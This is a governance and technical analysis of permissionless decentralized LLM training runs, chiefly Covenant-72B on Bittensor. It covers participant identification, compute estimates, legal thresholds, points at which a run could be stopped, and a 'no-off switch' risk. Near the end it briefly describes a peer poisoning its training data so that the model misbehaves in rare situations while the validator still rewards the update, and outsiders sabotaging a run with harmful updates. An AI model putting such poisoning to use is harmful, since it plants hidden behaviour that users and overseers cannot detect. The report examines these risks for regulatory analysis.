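The 72-billion-parameter run shows how hard it is to count participants from a blockchain. On average, 24.4 peers submitted an update in each round, and the validator used updates from 16.9 of them, with a maximum of 20. Long-serving peers are counted in every round they joined, so these averages don't show how many different peers took part. Lidin and colleagues counted UIDs on the blockchain and found at least 70 different peers over the whole run. They describe this as a lower bound because a UID can change owners, and two peers that held the same UID at different times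 count as one.

The count can also overstate the number of operators, because one operator can hold several UIDs. If three operators use slot 12 one after another and a fourth holds slots 13 to 20, there are nine UIDs but only four operators. The figure of 70 is therefore a lower bound on the number of separate registrations that contributed, but fewer than 70 people or companies may be behind them.

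It is unlikely that a few operators were posing as dozens of small peers, given the hardware each peer needed and how Gauntlet favored strong peers. But a company with hundreds of processors could easily have run several full-sized peers.

An outsider could improve on the UID count by using the archive to list every hotkey that held each slot, then grouping the hotkeys by coldkey. Listing the hotkeys would separate successive users of a slot, and grouping them would combine peers that openly share an owner. The result would still be imperfect, because participants can replace their keys. A hotkey owner can move a registration to a new hotkey for a small fee, so one peer may appear under two addresses.

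Replacing a coldkey takes longer. The owner must announce the new address on the blockchain and wait about five days, so an outsider can connect the old address to the new one. Owners usually do this to escape from a thief who has obtained the old key, but an older Bittensor guide also gives instructions for transferring ownership to somebody else, and an outsider cannot tell the two apart on the blockchain. A seller can also avoid the procedure by giving the buyer the secret phrase that generates the key, and the blockchain then records no change.

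Some facts about participants are missing from the blockchain. Neither network requires participants to provide a legal name or country. A published internet address may indicate where a server is, but it could belong to a relay in another country. The reward entries do not show whether a participant owns its processors or rents them by the hour. They also reveal little about motive, since a hobbyist, a company and a government agency would all receive tokens in the same way.

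### Companies that may know who the participants are

Companies that participants deal with may hold much of the missing information in their private records. To convert its earnings to ordinary money, a peer will often sell its tokens on a cryptocurrency exchange. In many countries, exchanges must verify their customers' identities. If an investigator can follow payments from a peer's coldkey to an exchange, the exchange may be able to link those payments to a customer's name and bank account.

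Cloud storage companies are another possible source of information about participants. The peers in the 72-billion-parameter run kept their buckets at Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, so it is clear which company to ask. Cloudflare may have an email address, billing details and records of the internet addresses that connected to each account.

Hosting companies that rent out graphics processors usually know who pays for the machines and which building they are in. Finding the right company is difficult because the blockchain identifies it only if a peer publishes an address that reveals it. Organizers sometimes name the companies themselves. For example, Nous Research named Oracle, Northern Data, Lambda Labs, Crusoe and the Andromeda Cluster as the suppliers of computing power for a 15-billion-parameter test run in 2024. Organizers may also hold their own records of participants,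 since Nous screened its early contributors before admitting them.

Each company has only part of the information. An exchange may know who sold some tokens but not what work earned them. A hosting company may know who rented eight processors but not what the processors computed. An investigator would usually need legal authority to obtain these records, and would then have to combine them with the dates, keys and payments on the blockchain. This is harder when the companies are in different countries or the customer is a reseller. A participant who owns the hardware and never sells the tokens may leave no useful record with an exchange or a hosting company.

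## Estimating the size of a run from public data

The blockchain shows which peers a network paid, but not how many FLOP they used for training, so an outsider has to estimate that from other public sources. A downloadable checkpoint gives the number of parameters. The training code gives the settings for each round, such as how much text a peer should process. Update files show which peers submitted work and when, and a dashboard may display a running count of tokens.

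The standard estimate needs only two of these numbers:

C ≈ 6 × N × D

Training compute can be estimated as C ≈ 6ND, where C is the compute in FLOP, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. Processing a token takes roughly one multiplication and one addition per parameter. Working out how to change the parameters takes about twice as much arithmetic, so the total is about six operations per parameter for each token. The formula leaves out some smaller calculations but usually gives the right order of magnitude. INTELLECT-1, for example, had 10 billion parameters and trained on 1 trillion tokens, so it used about 6 × 10^22 FLOP. *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing power used in AI, gives the same figure.

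### What the dashboards show

INTELLECT-1's dashboard showed training progress, performance measures, a leaderboard of contributors and a map of their locations, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Prime Intellect trains first distributed LLM across three continents*. Thirty sponsors supplied machines for the run. Prime Intellect's *Rent & Contribute Compute* told contributors to rent eight H100 chips through the company's platform and said their machine would then appear on the map. The company therefore had its own records of the rented machines. An outsider could test the published checkpoints but had no obvious way to confirm that each machine on the map was doing the work shown.

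Psyche's dashboard shows live statistics on training progress and active models. Nous Research used it to display the Consilience run and the smaller experiments that followed, which compared mixtures of training data. Outsiders can compare the dashboard with the coordinator's entries on Solana, which show the phase of the run, and with the resulting models, which Psyche Foundation publishes on Hugging Face. The models' names also indicate their training data. One called "dm-fwedu-dclm-stack-nmath" appears to have been trained on four of the datasets that Nous had said it was mixing: FineWeb-Edu, DCLM, Stack-Edu and Nemotron-CC-Math.

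Pluralis shows the most detail. Its dashboard covers loss, speed, benchmark scores, the number and location of machines, and live statistics for each machine. Pluralis' *Running Agora* tells contributors to look for their machine under their Hugging Face username, so viewers can also link a machine to an online account.

Nearly all of these figures pass through Pluralis. Avraham and colleagues describe the company's monitoring program, which regularly reads a shared directory where each machine is listed. A machine's entry expires when it leaves, so the company's database is the only lasting record of who took part. Contributors' machines also send statistics, such as processor and memory use, to a Pluralis server. The loss and the amount of text processed come from "trainers", programs that pass text through the model's stages. The monitor accepts these reports only if they carry a valid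 signature from a trainer, which stops contributors from forging them. The signatures do not protect the public against false figures from Pluralis, because the company ran all the trainers.

A snapshot from about the day the run opened to the public gives an idea of what an outsider could calculate. The dashboard of Avraham and colleagues showed 61 machines processing 122,000 tokens a second. Their chips had a combined maximum speed of 2.84 × 10^16 FLOP per second, and Pluralis operated 92% of that capacity. The dashboard also reported that the chips were spending 20.5% of their maximum speed on useful training. That looks like a separate measurement, but it follows from the other numbers:

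6 × 8 billion × 122,000 ≈ 5.9 × 10^15 FLOP per second

Dividing this by the combined maximum gives 20.6%. If the token count were wrong, the utilization figure would be wrong too.

The totals for the whole run agree less closely. Avraham and colleagues report 500 billion tokens and a measured 3.08 × 10^22 FLOP, whereas the formula gives 2.6 × 10^22 for 8.6 billion parameters. Agora's machines repeat some calculations to save memory, which may account for part of the difference. Pluralis' *What is Agora?* lists 531.8 billion tokens for the same run, without explaining the extra 31.8 billion. An error of about 20% seems normal for this kind of estimate, even when the operator publishes a lot about the run.

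Outsiders depend less on the organizer's dashboard for Templar because much of its raw data is public. With enough patience, they could build their own from the scores, update files and checkpoints.

Pluralis still linked to its live dashboard on 24 November 2026, two months after a test run with a 13-billion-parameter model. It is unclear whether the other networks' dashboards were still working by then. Templar's subnet took the name Teutonic after Covenant AI left, according to BlockEden.xyz's *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026).

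### The Covenant-72B run

The Covenant-72B run on Templar is the best test of how well a run's size can be estimated from public data. Covenant AI's *Checkpoint-One* dates the launch to 12 September 2025, and the company announced the finished model on 10 March 2026. The model has 72.7 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens, nearly all web text.

Lidin and colleagues expected each peer to have at least eight of Nvidia's B200 data-center chips, and some peers had more. In each round, a peer trained for 30 steps. Each step used 192 passages of 2,048 tokens. The peer then compressed its pseudo-gradient with a method called SparseLoCo, which works as follows:

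1. The software divides the parameters into blocks of 4,096 and keeps only the 64 largest changes in each block.
2. It stores each of these changes in 2 bits, plus 12 bits for its position in the block.
3. It saves most of what it left out and adds that to the next round's changes, so that small but persistent changes eventually get through.

Compression makes an update about 146 times smaller. At 14 bits for each of the 64 changes, an update for the whole model is about 2 gigabytes. An outsider who knows the compression settings can work out the size of the model from a single update file, even before the organizer releases a checkpoint.

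Lidin and colleagues kept more peers active (24.4 on average) than contributed to the model (16.9) so that replacements were ready when peers left. Participation was still lower than they had planned. Near step 80,000, they held the learning rate, which controls the size of each change to the model, constant for 13,500 steps because the run needed more time to reach its token target.

Covenant-72B took 70 seconds to exchange updates, compared with 8.3 minutes for INTELLECT-1, although Covenant-72B's model was seven times larger. INTELLECT-1 used up to 14 machines, each with eight H100s, and trained for about 38 minutes between exchanges.

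Lidin and colleagues compared the finished model with INTELLECT-1, Consilience and LLaMA-2-70B. Meta trained LLaMA-2-70B in a conventional data center and released it in 2023. The compute figures below come from the formula, and the test scores are percentages of correct answers.

| | INTELLECT-1 | Consilience | Covenant-72B | LLaMA-2-70B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 10 billion | 40 billion | 72 billion | 70 billion |
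| Tokens | 1 trillion | 1.2 trillion | 1.1 trillion | 2 trillion |
| Estimated FLOP | 6 × 10^22 | 2.9 × 10^23 | 4.8 × 10^23 | 8.4 × 10^23 |
| MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 32.7 | 24.2 | 67.1 | 65.6 |
| ARC-Challenge (harder science questions) | 44.8 | 31.1 | 56.8 | 57.4 |
| HellaSwag (sentence completion) | 70.3 | 63.7 | 80.6 | 84.3 |
| PIQA (physical reasoning) | 77.4 | 76.1 | 81.6 | 82.6 |

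Covenant-72B performs much better than the two whitelisted models and about as well as LLaMA-2-70B. The comparison is rough because the models were trained on different data with different recipes. LLaMA-2-70B is also a low bar for 2026. In the AI research newsletter *ImportAI 449*, Clark writes that people would have been pleased with Covenant-72B in 2023 or 2024 but might find it old-fashioned now.

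The Consilience column shows that more compute does not always produce a more capable model. The Consilience checkpoint took almost five times as much compute as INTELLECT-1 but scored lower on all four tests. Its MMLU score of 24.2 is no better than guessing, because each question has four possible answers.

### Checking the estimate

The formula's estimate for Covenant-72B is simple:

6 × 72.7 billion × 1.1 trillion ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

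The participation figures offer a way to cross-check it. In an average round, the updates that entered the model should represent about 200 million tokens:

30 steps × 192 passages × 2,048 tokens × 16.9 peers ≈ 200 million

At that rate, 1.1 trillion tokens would take about 5,500 rounds. A round lasted about 21 minutes, so the run would need 80 days and average roughly 7 × 10^16 FLOP per second.

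Lidin and colleagues number their final checkpoint 6,190. This is apparently the number of rounds, and it is 12% higher than the calculation predicts. At 200 million tokens per round, the run would have used 1.23 trillion tokens and 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. TAO Daily's *Templar (SN3) Completes Pre-Training of Covenant72B* also puts the total at roughly 1.2 trillion tokens. The lower published figure may be due to Covenant AI's correction for updates that failed to upload.

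This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because the cross-check repeats most of Covenant AI's own calculation. As in Templar's first run, nobody could count the tokens exactly, so the company estimates the total from the number of active peers, the expected batch size, the number of steps and the length of each passage. If peers routinely processed twice as much text as expected, both estimates would be too low. Covenant AI says it usually notices when peers speed up and shortens the time allowed for training, but an outsider would have to take its word for that.

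Hardware gives a more independent limit. With eight chips per peer, the 16.9 contributing peers had about 135 B200s. Nvidia rates each B200 at about 2.25 × 10^15 FLOP per second at the 16-bit precision common in training. The estimate implies that the chips ran at about 24% of that speed during the training part of each round. This is plausible, but a well-run data center can do better. The Pluralis dashboard gives 40% as its conventional reference. If Templar's peers had reached 40% for all 6,190 rounds, the total would have been about 9 × 10^23 FLOP. It could have been higher if some peers had more than eight chips.

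Outsiders can also check a compute estimate by downloading the model and repeating its benchmark tests. K2, a 65-billion-parameter model trained in a conventional cluster, used about 5.5 × 10^23 FLOP by the same formula and scored 65.5 on MMLU. Covenant-72B's similar score makes it unlikely that its true compute was ten times lower than estimated. The comparison is too coarse to distinguish 5 × 10^23 from 9 × 10^23 FLOP, since better data can easily make up for a difference of that size.

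If every round took 21 minutes, 6,190 rounds would last 91 days, but Epoch AI described the run as still in progress on 29 December 2025, 108 days after the launch. The network probably stopped or slowed down at times. Covenant AI had reported early on that the validator sometimes ran out of memory, which could leave peers out of step with one another. The upload times of the update files, if anyone kept them, would show when the stoppages or slowdowns happened.

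### Epoch AI's much higher figure

Epoch AI gave the network's speed in December 2025 as 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second, about 13 times the estimate above. It published no calculation for the number.

The network cannot have sustained 9 × 10^17 FLOP per second for long, because at that speed it would have finished all 1.1 trillion tokens in about six days. A temporary rush of new peers doesn't explain the gap either, because the validator never used more than 20 updates in a round and used 16.9 on average.

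Epoch AI may have used the chips' theoretical maximum speed instead of their actual speed. A B200 can perform about 4.5 × 10^15 operations a second at 8-bit precision. The average of 24.4 active peers, with eight chips each, would have a combined maximum of 8.8 × 10^17, very close to Epoch AI's number. But Epoch AI calls its figure "effective throughput", which normally means the speed after idle time and other losses. The gap remains unexplained without Epoch AI's calculation.

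This would be a serious mistake for a regulator. Multiplying Epoch AI's speed figure by 91 days gives 7 × 10^24 FLOP, which would put the run well inside the range that the proposed treaty bans and not far below the EU's threshold for systemic risk.

### Where the run falls against the thresholds

Training Covenant-72B took 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP, nearly five times the EU's indicative figure for a general-purpose model. That is about 1/20 of the EU's systemic-risk threshold and 1/200 of California's. The proposed treaty would require approval and monitoring for a run of this size, but would not ban it.

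The errors discussed above are too small to change the result under European or Californian law, but they matter for the treaty, which would ban training above 10^24 FLOP, only about twice the estimate. Whether the run exceeds that limit could depend on how the treaty counts discarded work. About 30% of active peers' updates never entered the model. If those peers trained as much as the others, the whole network used about 6.9 × 10^23 FLOP. If all the peers had also run their chips at 40% of maximum speed, the total would have been about 1.3 × 10^24, which is above the limit.

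The other runs are easier to classify. Consilience is above the EU's indicative figure, and INTELLECT-1 and Pluralis-8B are below it. All three fall within the range that the treaty would monitor. Pluralis's test in September 2026 used a larger model than its May run but only 62.4 billion tokens, so its total of about 5 × 10^21 FLOP is below every threshold.

### Training that the estimate misses

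This kind of estimate covers one run, which may be only part of a model's training. Nous Research planned to use Psyche to train a version of its Hermes 4 model, starting from ByteDance's existing 36-billion-parameter model. Psyche's dashboard could show only the training that Nous added. An outsider would have to estimate separately the much larger amount of computing that ByteDance used to build the original model.

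Training can also continue after the public run ends. Covenant AI trained the finished Covenant-72B outside the network on another 14.8 billion tokens of conversations and worked examples. This added only about 1.3% to the total compute but turned a model that continues text into a chatbot. The chatbot scored 64.7 on an instruction-following test, compared with 45.5 for K2's chat version and 40.7 for LLaMA-2's. The public knows about this stage because Covenant AI described it. Anyone who downloads the free checkpoint can do the same in private, perhaps to add abilities that the original developers left out.

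A short stage of training can matter even within the main run. The last 14.2 billion tokens of Covenant-72B's pre-training, which included more code, mathematics and instructions, raised its MMLU score from 62.5 to 67.1. An outsider who looked only at total compute would hardly notice that stage.

The organizer could also lie. At present, an organizer has more reason to exaggerate, because a large run attracts contributors and token buyers. A checkpoint limits exaggeration somewhat, since the organizer cannot pass off a 10-billion-parameter model as a 72-billion-parameter one. But if a law imposed duties above a threshold, an organizer might prefer to understate the total. It could do part of the training privately, then publish the improved model as if the network had produced it.

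Templar's design offers a way to detect this. Anyone who had saved the selected updates could apply their average to one checkpoint, as the peers do, and see whether the result matched the next checkpoint. A large mismatch would suggest that some of the training had happened elsewhere. For Covenant-72B, this would have meant saving about 17 files of 2 gigabytes in every round before the peers deleted them, a total of roughly 200 terabytes.

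## From seeing a run to controlling it

Outsiders could watch the Covenant-72B run for months, so an authority would have had time to write to the organizers, ask a court for an order or persuade a supplier to cut them off. But these steps work only if somebody has a legal duty to respond or the practical ability to stop the training.

### The provider under the EU AI Act

The duties in the EU AI Act fall on a model's provider. According to the European Commission, this is the entity that develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name or trademark. Offering the model for download counts as placing it on the market. Covenant AI seems to fit the definition, since it organized the training and released the model under its own name. Strangers did most of the computing, but a company that has others develop its model is still the provider.

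A website that hosts the files does not become the provider, according to *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025), artificialintelligenceact.eu's summary of the Commission's guidelines. The amended AI Act covers providers in any country, according to the article on scope in the law firm Osborne Clarke's copy of the text, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

It is less certain who the provider is in a network with no company in Covenant AI's position. When a consortium develops a model, the provider is usually its coordinator or the consortium itself, depending on the facts and the contracts. The peers in a permissionless network may have no contract with one another, so a regulator would have to rely on facts such as who controlled the code and who published the model. If the organizers explicitly excluded use in the EU, a company that built the model into a product there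 would take on the provider's duties. The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the EU can give an authoritative interpretation.

Covenant-72B is large enough to count as a general-purpose model but far below the systemic-risk threshold. Covenant AI would therefore have no safety duties under the Act unless the Commission designated the model individually. Its remaining duties depend on whether the model qualifies for the open-source exemption:

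| Duty | With the exemption | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Keep technical documentation for authorities | No | Yes |
| Give documentation to companies that build on the model | No | Yes |
| Appoint a representative in the EU, if based elsewhere | No | Yes |
| Have a copyright policy | Yes | Yes |
| Publish a summary of the training content | Yes | Yes |

To qualify for the exemption, a provider must publish the parameters and release the model under a free license, without monetizing it. Particle News' *Covenant AI quits Bittensor over centralization claims as TAO falls* reports that Covenant-72B has an Apache license, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute it. Most of the signs of monetization listed by artificialintelligenceact.eu involve charging users, for example for commercial licenses or hosted access. Covenant AI gave the model away, so the exemption probably applies. However,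 none of the listed signs covers a token whose price may rise when the model succeeds, and a regulator could argue that such a token is another way to monetize the model.

The summary of training content would be awkward for any permissionless network to write. Covenant AI can describe the text it assigned to peers, but it cannot guarantee that they trained only on that text.

Besides imposing fines, the EU can now order a provider to recall a model. A recall could stop Covenant AI from offering the model, but it would not delete copies people have already downloaded.

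### The developer in California and New York

Neither state's law would impose duties on Covenant AI for this model, which is below the 10^26 threshold that both New York and California use. The laws' definitions would matter for a much larger network.

The California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025) defines a frontier developer as a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of" a model above that threshold. "Initiated" fits an organizer like Covenant AI even if other people own the hardware. An ordinary peer would probably fall outside the definition, which also depends on how much computing power the person used or intended to use.

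California's list of definitions does not include "person". The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines the term to include any nongovernmental "group of persons acting in concert". New York's attorney general could argue that peers who run the same software to build one model are such a group. The peers could answer that they have never met or agreed on anything. The Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so the courts have not yet had a chance to decide.

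New York's law covers only models developed, deployed or operating at least partly in the state. A single peer there might bring a worldwide run within its scope, but the state would first have to find the peer behind a pseudonymous key. Companies that only host or use other people's models are not frontier developers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), so the law probably doesn't cover a company that only stores the peers' files.

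New York also uses California's $500 million revenue test for the strictest duties, and both states include the revenue of a developer's affiliates. An affiliate controls the developer, is controlled by it or shares an owner with it, so independent peers' revenue would not count. A small company could therefore organize a run above 10^26 operations without having to write a safety framework. It would still have to publish a short transparency report, with facts such as the release date and intended uses. It would also have to report critical safety incidents within 15 days in California or 72 hours in New York.

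New York's penalty clause mentions only large frontier developers, so it is unclear what the state could do if a smaller one ignored these duties. If a court treated the whole network as one "person", it would also have to decide whose revenue to count. The California Legislature found that models from smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in future, and that the state may then need more legislation.

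None of these laws would have required Covenant AI to get permission before it started training. The treaty proposed by Scher and colleagues would have, but it is not in force. An authority that wanted to stop the run would have had to find another legal basis or rely on persuasion.

### Who could stop a run

An authority with the power to stop Covenant-72B could have started with Covenant AI. The company wrote the training code and chose the settings, and its founder, Sam Dare, was publicly known. It also made decisions during the run, such as extending one phase to reach the token target. An order to stop would have taken away the people who fixed faults and released updates. Someone else could have continued with the public code and the latest checkpoint, but they would also have had to keep the peers taking part and the payments going.

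The validator with the most stake had more immediate control, because it chose the updates. If it had rejected them all, the model would have stopped improving even if the peers kept working. Another validator could then have taken over by attracting more stake. Some large stakeholders are easy to identify. Disrupts' *Yuma hits $200m staked on Bittensor as AI-crypto rails draw enterprise* (2026) describes Yuma, a subsidiary of the cryptocurrency company DCG. However, a large stake in Bittensor as a whole does not make a company the leading validator on a particular subnet.

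Cloudflare, which stored the peers' updates, may have been the easiest to reach. If it had closed the accounts, the peers could not have averaged their work. The run could have resumed with another storage company, but only after Covenant AI had adapted the software and persuaded the peers to move.

The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that three people, known as the triumvirate, manage the account that authorizes upgrades to Bittensor's blockchain. The account is a multisig, so a change needs signatures from several key holders. An upgrade could presumably cut off a subnet's payments. The approved operators who add new blocks could also, in principle, leave out the validators' scores. Either action would remove the peers' financial reason to continue, though it wouldn't switch off their processors.

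Token exchanges have a weaker form of the same control. If large exchanges stopped trading TAO, peers would find it harder to turn their earnings into money for electricity and rent. Some might sell elsewhere, or keep training in the hope that the price would recover.

Other networks are easier to stop. Pluralis could have ended its Agora run by turning off the trainers, and Prime Intellect could have ended INTELLECT-2 by turning off its trusted cluster. Strangers could join both runs, but each run depended on a company that a court could order to stop.

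### Covenant AI leaves Bittensor

On 9 April 2026, a month after announcing the finished model, Covenant AI said it was leaving Bittensor. By then it ran three subnets: Templar, Basilica for computing power, and Grail for fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. Dare wrote on X that the promise that no single entity controls Bittensor "is a lie".

Dare accused Bittensor's co-founder, Jacob Steeves, of suspending payments to the three subnets, taking away Covenant AI's power to moderate its own community channels, and declaring its infrastructure obsolete. Dare also said that Steeves timed large token sales to pressure the company. Dare's broadest accusation was that Steeves effectively controls the triumvirate and changes the network whenever he chooses.

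Steeves denied having any power to suspend payments. He said on X that he had sold some of his tokens in the three subnets because they were not running and were using "burn code", which destroys rewards instead of paying them out. Trading a subnet's token affects the rewards the subnet receives, so his sales had an effect, but he said anyone else's trades would have worked the same way. He put the sales at less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He acknowledged temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts, saying Dare was removing honest criticism. According to The Block, he did not respond to the accusation about the triumvirate.

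Bittensor's archive could help settle the argument about payments. An investigator could compare each subnet's rewards with the trades in its token to see whether the rewards fell as expected from the trades or stopped for some other reason. The archive cannot show whether one person privately influences the other key holders.

The blockchain also made a large sale visible within hours. TAO Daily's *The Bittensor Schism* (2026) reports two transfers, of 34,700 and 2,506 TAO, and says that Dare sold subnet tokens worth roughly $10 million around the time of the announcement. The Defiant's *TAO Tanks 20% as Major Subnet Developer Accuses Bittensor Founder* cautions that nobody had independently verified the allegation and that Dare had not publicly addressed it. The blockchain entries prove that a wallet moved the tokens, but linking the wallet to Dare takes other evidence. Readers also can't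 tell from the entries whether the seller wanted to profit from followers or had lost confidence in the network.

TAO fell from about $338 to $285 in two hours. It recovered briefly, then fell again to a low that TAO Daily puts at $262 and The Defiant at about $253. Templar's own token lost almost 63% in a day. If the number of tokens paid to peers had stayed the same, a peer that had been spending half its earnings on running costs would have been losing money. But Steeves said the subnets were already idle, so the crash does not show whether a lower price would drive peers out of an active run.

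The dispute supports part of Dare's case. Nobody contested that three people manage the upgrades, and a founder with large holdings can affect a subnet's income by trading. Within hours, Steeves announced that Bittensor would develop a new system of subnet ownership, based on how long a team commits its tokens. This suggests he has great influence over the rules, but it doesn't show that he can impose them alone. Another subnet owner, who uses the name Fish, said Steeves had built the first version of Templar and given Dare its owner key for free.

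But nobody tried to stop a training run against its participants' wishes. The model was finished, and its developers left voluntarily. Subnet 3 later continued without them under the name Teutonic. If an authority had closed down Covenant AI, it might likewise have found somebody else using the same slots and payment system a few months later.

### Could a network have no off switch?

Kryś and colleagues worry about a future network without any of these central points. They say most current systems have a single server that combines the updates, an organization that assigns the work and monitors the machines, or both. A fully peer-to-peer network would have neither. Participants would check and coordinate one another's work, and if a machine failed, the others would reorganize and continue.

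Such a network might also run the finished model. Authorities have some control over ordinary downloadable models because serving many users takes expensive hardware, usually in data centers. If thousands of independent machines shared that work, authorities could lose this control too.

*Protocol Learning, Decentralized Frontier Risk and the No-Off Problem* (Long, 2024) describes the same danger but argues that decentralized training would reduce risk overall. Long works at Pluralis, which has a commercial interest in that conclusion, though the paper still calls the danger the most significant long-term risk of the approach. A few people can cut the power to a company's data center, but a network's model keeps working as long as enough machines stay online to hold it. To stop it, participants would have to give up their income and leave at about the same time, and newcomers would have to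 choose not to replace them.

Long sees sabotage as a possible way to stop a dangerous model in an emergency. If a network checks only some updates and confiscates the deposits of participants it catches cheating, a government could join repeatedly, submit harmful updates and accept the lost deposits. This would fail if the network could verify every update almost perfectly and with little computation. Better protection against cheating therefore also makes a run harder to stop, and physically disrupting communications might be the only remaining option.

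Templar's checks are far from perfect, so sabotage might work there. Each peer needs eight B200 chips, so a government could fill all 20 places in a round with about 160 chips, a small purchase for a state. But its peers would first have to earn good ratings with honest work, and the software would limit the size of their harmful updates. The organizers could then return to an earlier checkpoint and exclude the saboteurs' keys. A single attack would probably cause only a delay, though repeated attacks might exhaust the honest peers' patience.

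Long's first argument for decentralized training is that a network could pool more computing than any single company has, which would make cooperation more attractive than racing. Smaller countries could contribute machines and gain partial ownership of a model they could never afford alone. To show that payment can assemble resources on this scale, Long compares Bitcoin mining, which used about 17 gigawatts on average in 2022, with the 0.24 gigawatts needed by the 350,000 H100 chips that Meta planned to buy by the end of 2024.

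Today's training networks are far smaller than that. Covenant-72B used updates from about 135 chips at a time, too few to change how large companies compete. Its peers also earned tokens instead of a share in the model. Tokens can give their holders influence over a network, but that influence can become concentrated in a few hands. *Is Decentralized AI Safer?* (2022) warns that a coordinated group could acquire enough voting tokens to take over a decentralized organization. Lui and Sun found that stake on Bittensor is concentrated, which makes this more than a theoretical concern.

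Long also argues that openness protects users from models with hidden dangerous behavior, because everyone knows the training data, the algorithms and any changes. But even a network as open as Templar has no way to prove what each peer trained on. A peer could mix in text designed to make the model misbehave in rare situations, and Gauntlet might still reward the update if it improved the model's ordinary predictions. Openness makes such an attack easier to investigate but doesn't rule it out, contrary to what Long suggests.

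The remaining argument assumes that no participant can obtain all of the model's parameters. A criminal then could not take a private copy and train away its safeguards, and any change would need the agreement of many participants. Covenant-72B lacks this protection because anyone can download and modify it. An authority could have stopped the training at several points, but after the release it could not have stopped people from using their own copies.

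Agora comes closer to Long's design, since no contributor can obtain the full model. But Pluralis can stop the training and can probably assemble the full model. If Pluralis handed its services over to the contributors, it would lose its privileged position, and an authority would no longer have the simplest way to stop the run.

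## Whether open networks will grow, and whether they would stay open

Permissionless runs are still too small to trigger the strictest legal duties, so their visibility will matter much more to regulators if the runs grow. In December 2025, Jaime Sevilla of Epoch AI reviewed more than 100 papers and concluded that training over the internet is technically feasible at the scale of the largest companies' models, but that decentralized networks are unlikely to assemble enough hardware for it this decade.

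### How fast the gap could close

Sevilla estimated that the largest decentralized training runs, including whitelisted ones, used between 6 × 10^22 and 6 × 10^23 FLOP. The largest conventional runs, such as the one for xAI's Grok 4, used roughly 1,000 times more. But the compute used in decentralized runs had grown 600,000-fold since 2020, or about 20-fold a year, compared with 5-fold a year for frontier runs.

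If both trends continued, the gap would shrink by a factor of 20/5 = 4 each year. The time needed to close a 1,000-fold gap would be:

t = log(1,000) / log(4) ≈ 5.0 years

Sevilla gives five and a half years, which corresponds to a gap of about 2,000-fold (4^5.5). The networks would therefore catch up between the end of 2030 and the middle of 2031.

Internet speeds probably won't prevent open networks from growing. INTELLECT-1 used only basic methods to reduce communication, and Sevilla calculates that stronger compression would allow a model eight times larger. Developers often increase the training text in proportion to the model, so such a run could use 64 times as much compute (8 × 8). Covenant-72B was seven times larger than INTELLECT-1 but trained on about the same amount of text, so it used only eight times as much compute. Increasing the text in proportion would have taken about seven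 times as many chips, or seven times as long.

Large networks also use compute less efficiently. In experiments that Sevilla cites, going from one training group to eight reduced quality as much as dividing the compute by 1.5. If every eightfold increase had the same effect, a network of 10,000 groups might need about six times as much compute as a data center to produce an equally good model (10,000 is about 4.4 eightfold increases, and 1.5^4.4 is about 6). Nobody has tested the method near that size.

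### Where the hardware could come from

There is plenty of hardware outside the largest data centers. Sevilla estimated the world's stock of AI chips at the equivalent of 15.7 million H100s, of which the largest site held less than 2%. Most of those chips have owners with other uses for them, so Sevilla looked at how much hardware earlier networks had attracted.

Folding@home, a volunteer project that simulates how proteins move, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 FLOP per second. At that speed, a network could complete a training run of about 2 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days, similar to the compute used to train models of GPT-4's generation. Bitcoin's equipment is worth about $30 billion. It cannot train AI models, but the same money would buy a one-gigawatt AI data center, enough for a training run of 3 × 10^27 FLOP.

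Long (2024), in *Decentralized Training Looms*, compares Folding@home with Bitcoin to argue that networks grow much larger when they pay participants. At its peak, Folding@home, which relied on volunteers, had only about 1/300 of the capacity of the chips that Meta planned to buy in 2024, while Bitcoin's paid miners used far more power than those chips would need. But Bitcoin is unusually easy to expand because its miners work independently and anyone can check a winning answer almost instantly. Participants in a training network must regularly exchange large files, and checking their work takes much more computation.

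Sevilla concludes from these examples that decentralized runs could become 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that their current growth could last three to six years. Those durations fit fourfold growth a year, the rate at which the gap is closing, but the networks themselves are growing 20-fold a year. At that rate, a network would reach the lower limit in 1.3 years and the upper one in 2.8. Frontier runs would grow about 97-fold in those 2.8 years, leaving even a network with Bitcoin's resources nearly 20 times behind. Sevilla's own figures therefore support a stronger doubt about parity than the review expresses.

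Sevilla thinks the largest networks could expand 30- to 3,000-fold, which implies a starting speed of about 10^17 FLOP per second. This also helps with the puzzle of Templar's speed, because the implied figure is close to the estimate of 7 × 10^16 for Covenant-72B and far below the 9 × 10^17 that the review gives for Templar.

A network could become important to regulators long before it caught up with the frontier. A training run with Folding@home's peak capacity would use twice as much compute as the EU's systemic-risk threshold and a fifth as much as California's. Such a run would need a network about 35 times faster than the one that trained Covenant-72B.

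### What happened in 2026

No larger permissionless run appears to have finished since Covenant-72B, which was within Sevilla's 2025 range. On the 20-fold trend, the largest run would have reached about 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2026, but growth seems to have fallen well short of that.

Pluralis expanded quickly from a low base. Its May 2026 run used about 16 times as much compute as its September 2025 run, but the next run was a smaller systems test. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3, the successor to its reinforcement-learning run, in a conventional centralized setting. In October 2026 the Decentralization Research Center, which studies alternatives to concentrated AI, also found that frontier-scale training remained concentrated, and added that most of these alternatives do not depend on matching the frontier.

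Bittensor's Subnet 3 has the most ambitious plan. Jacob Steeves, known online as Const, launched the subnet's new project, Teutonic, four days after Covenant AI left. TAO Daily quotes him promising a model with 1 trillion parameters.

A larger model does not necessarily use more training compute. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes a starting point for a 110-billion-parameter model, whose parameters were still random numbers in August 2026. The model is a mixture of experts, so it uses only some of its parameters, about 7.3 billion, for each token. Only those count in the compute formula, so the model would have to train on about 11 trillion tokens to match the compute used to train Covenant-72B.

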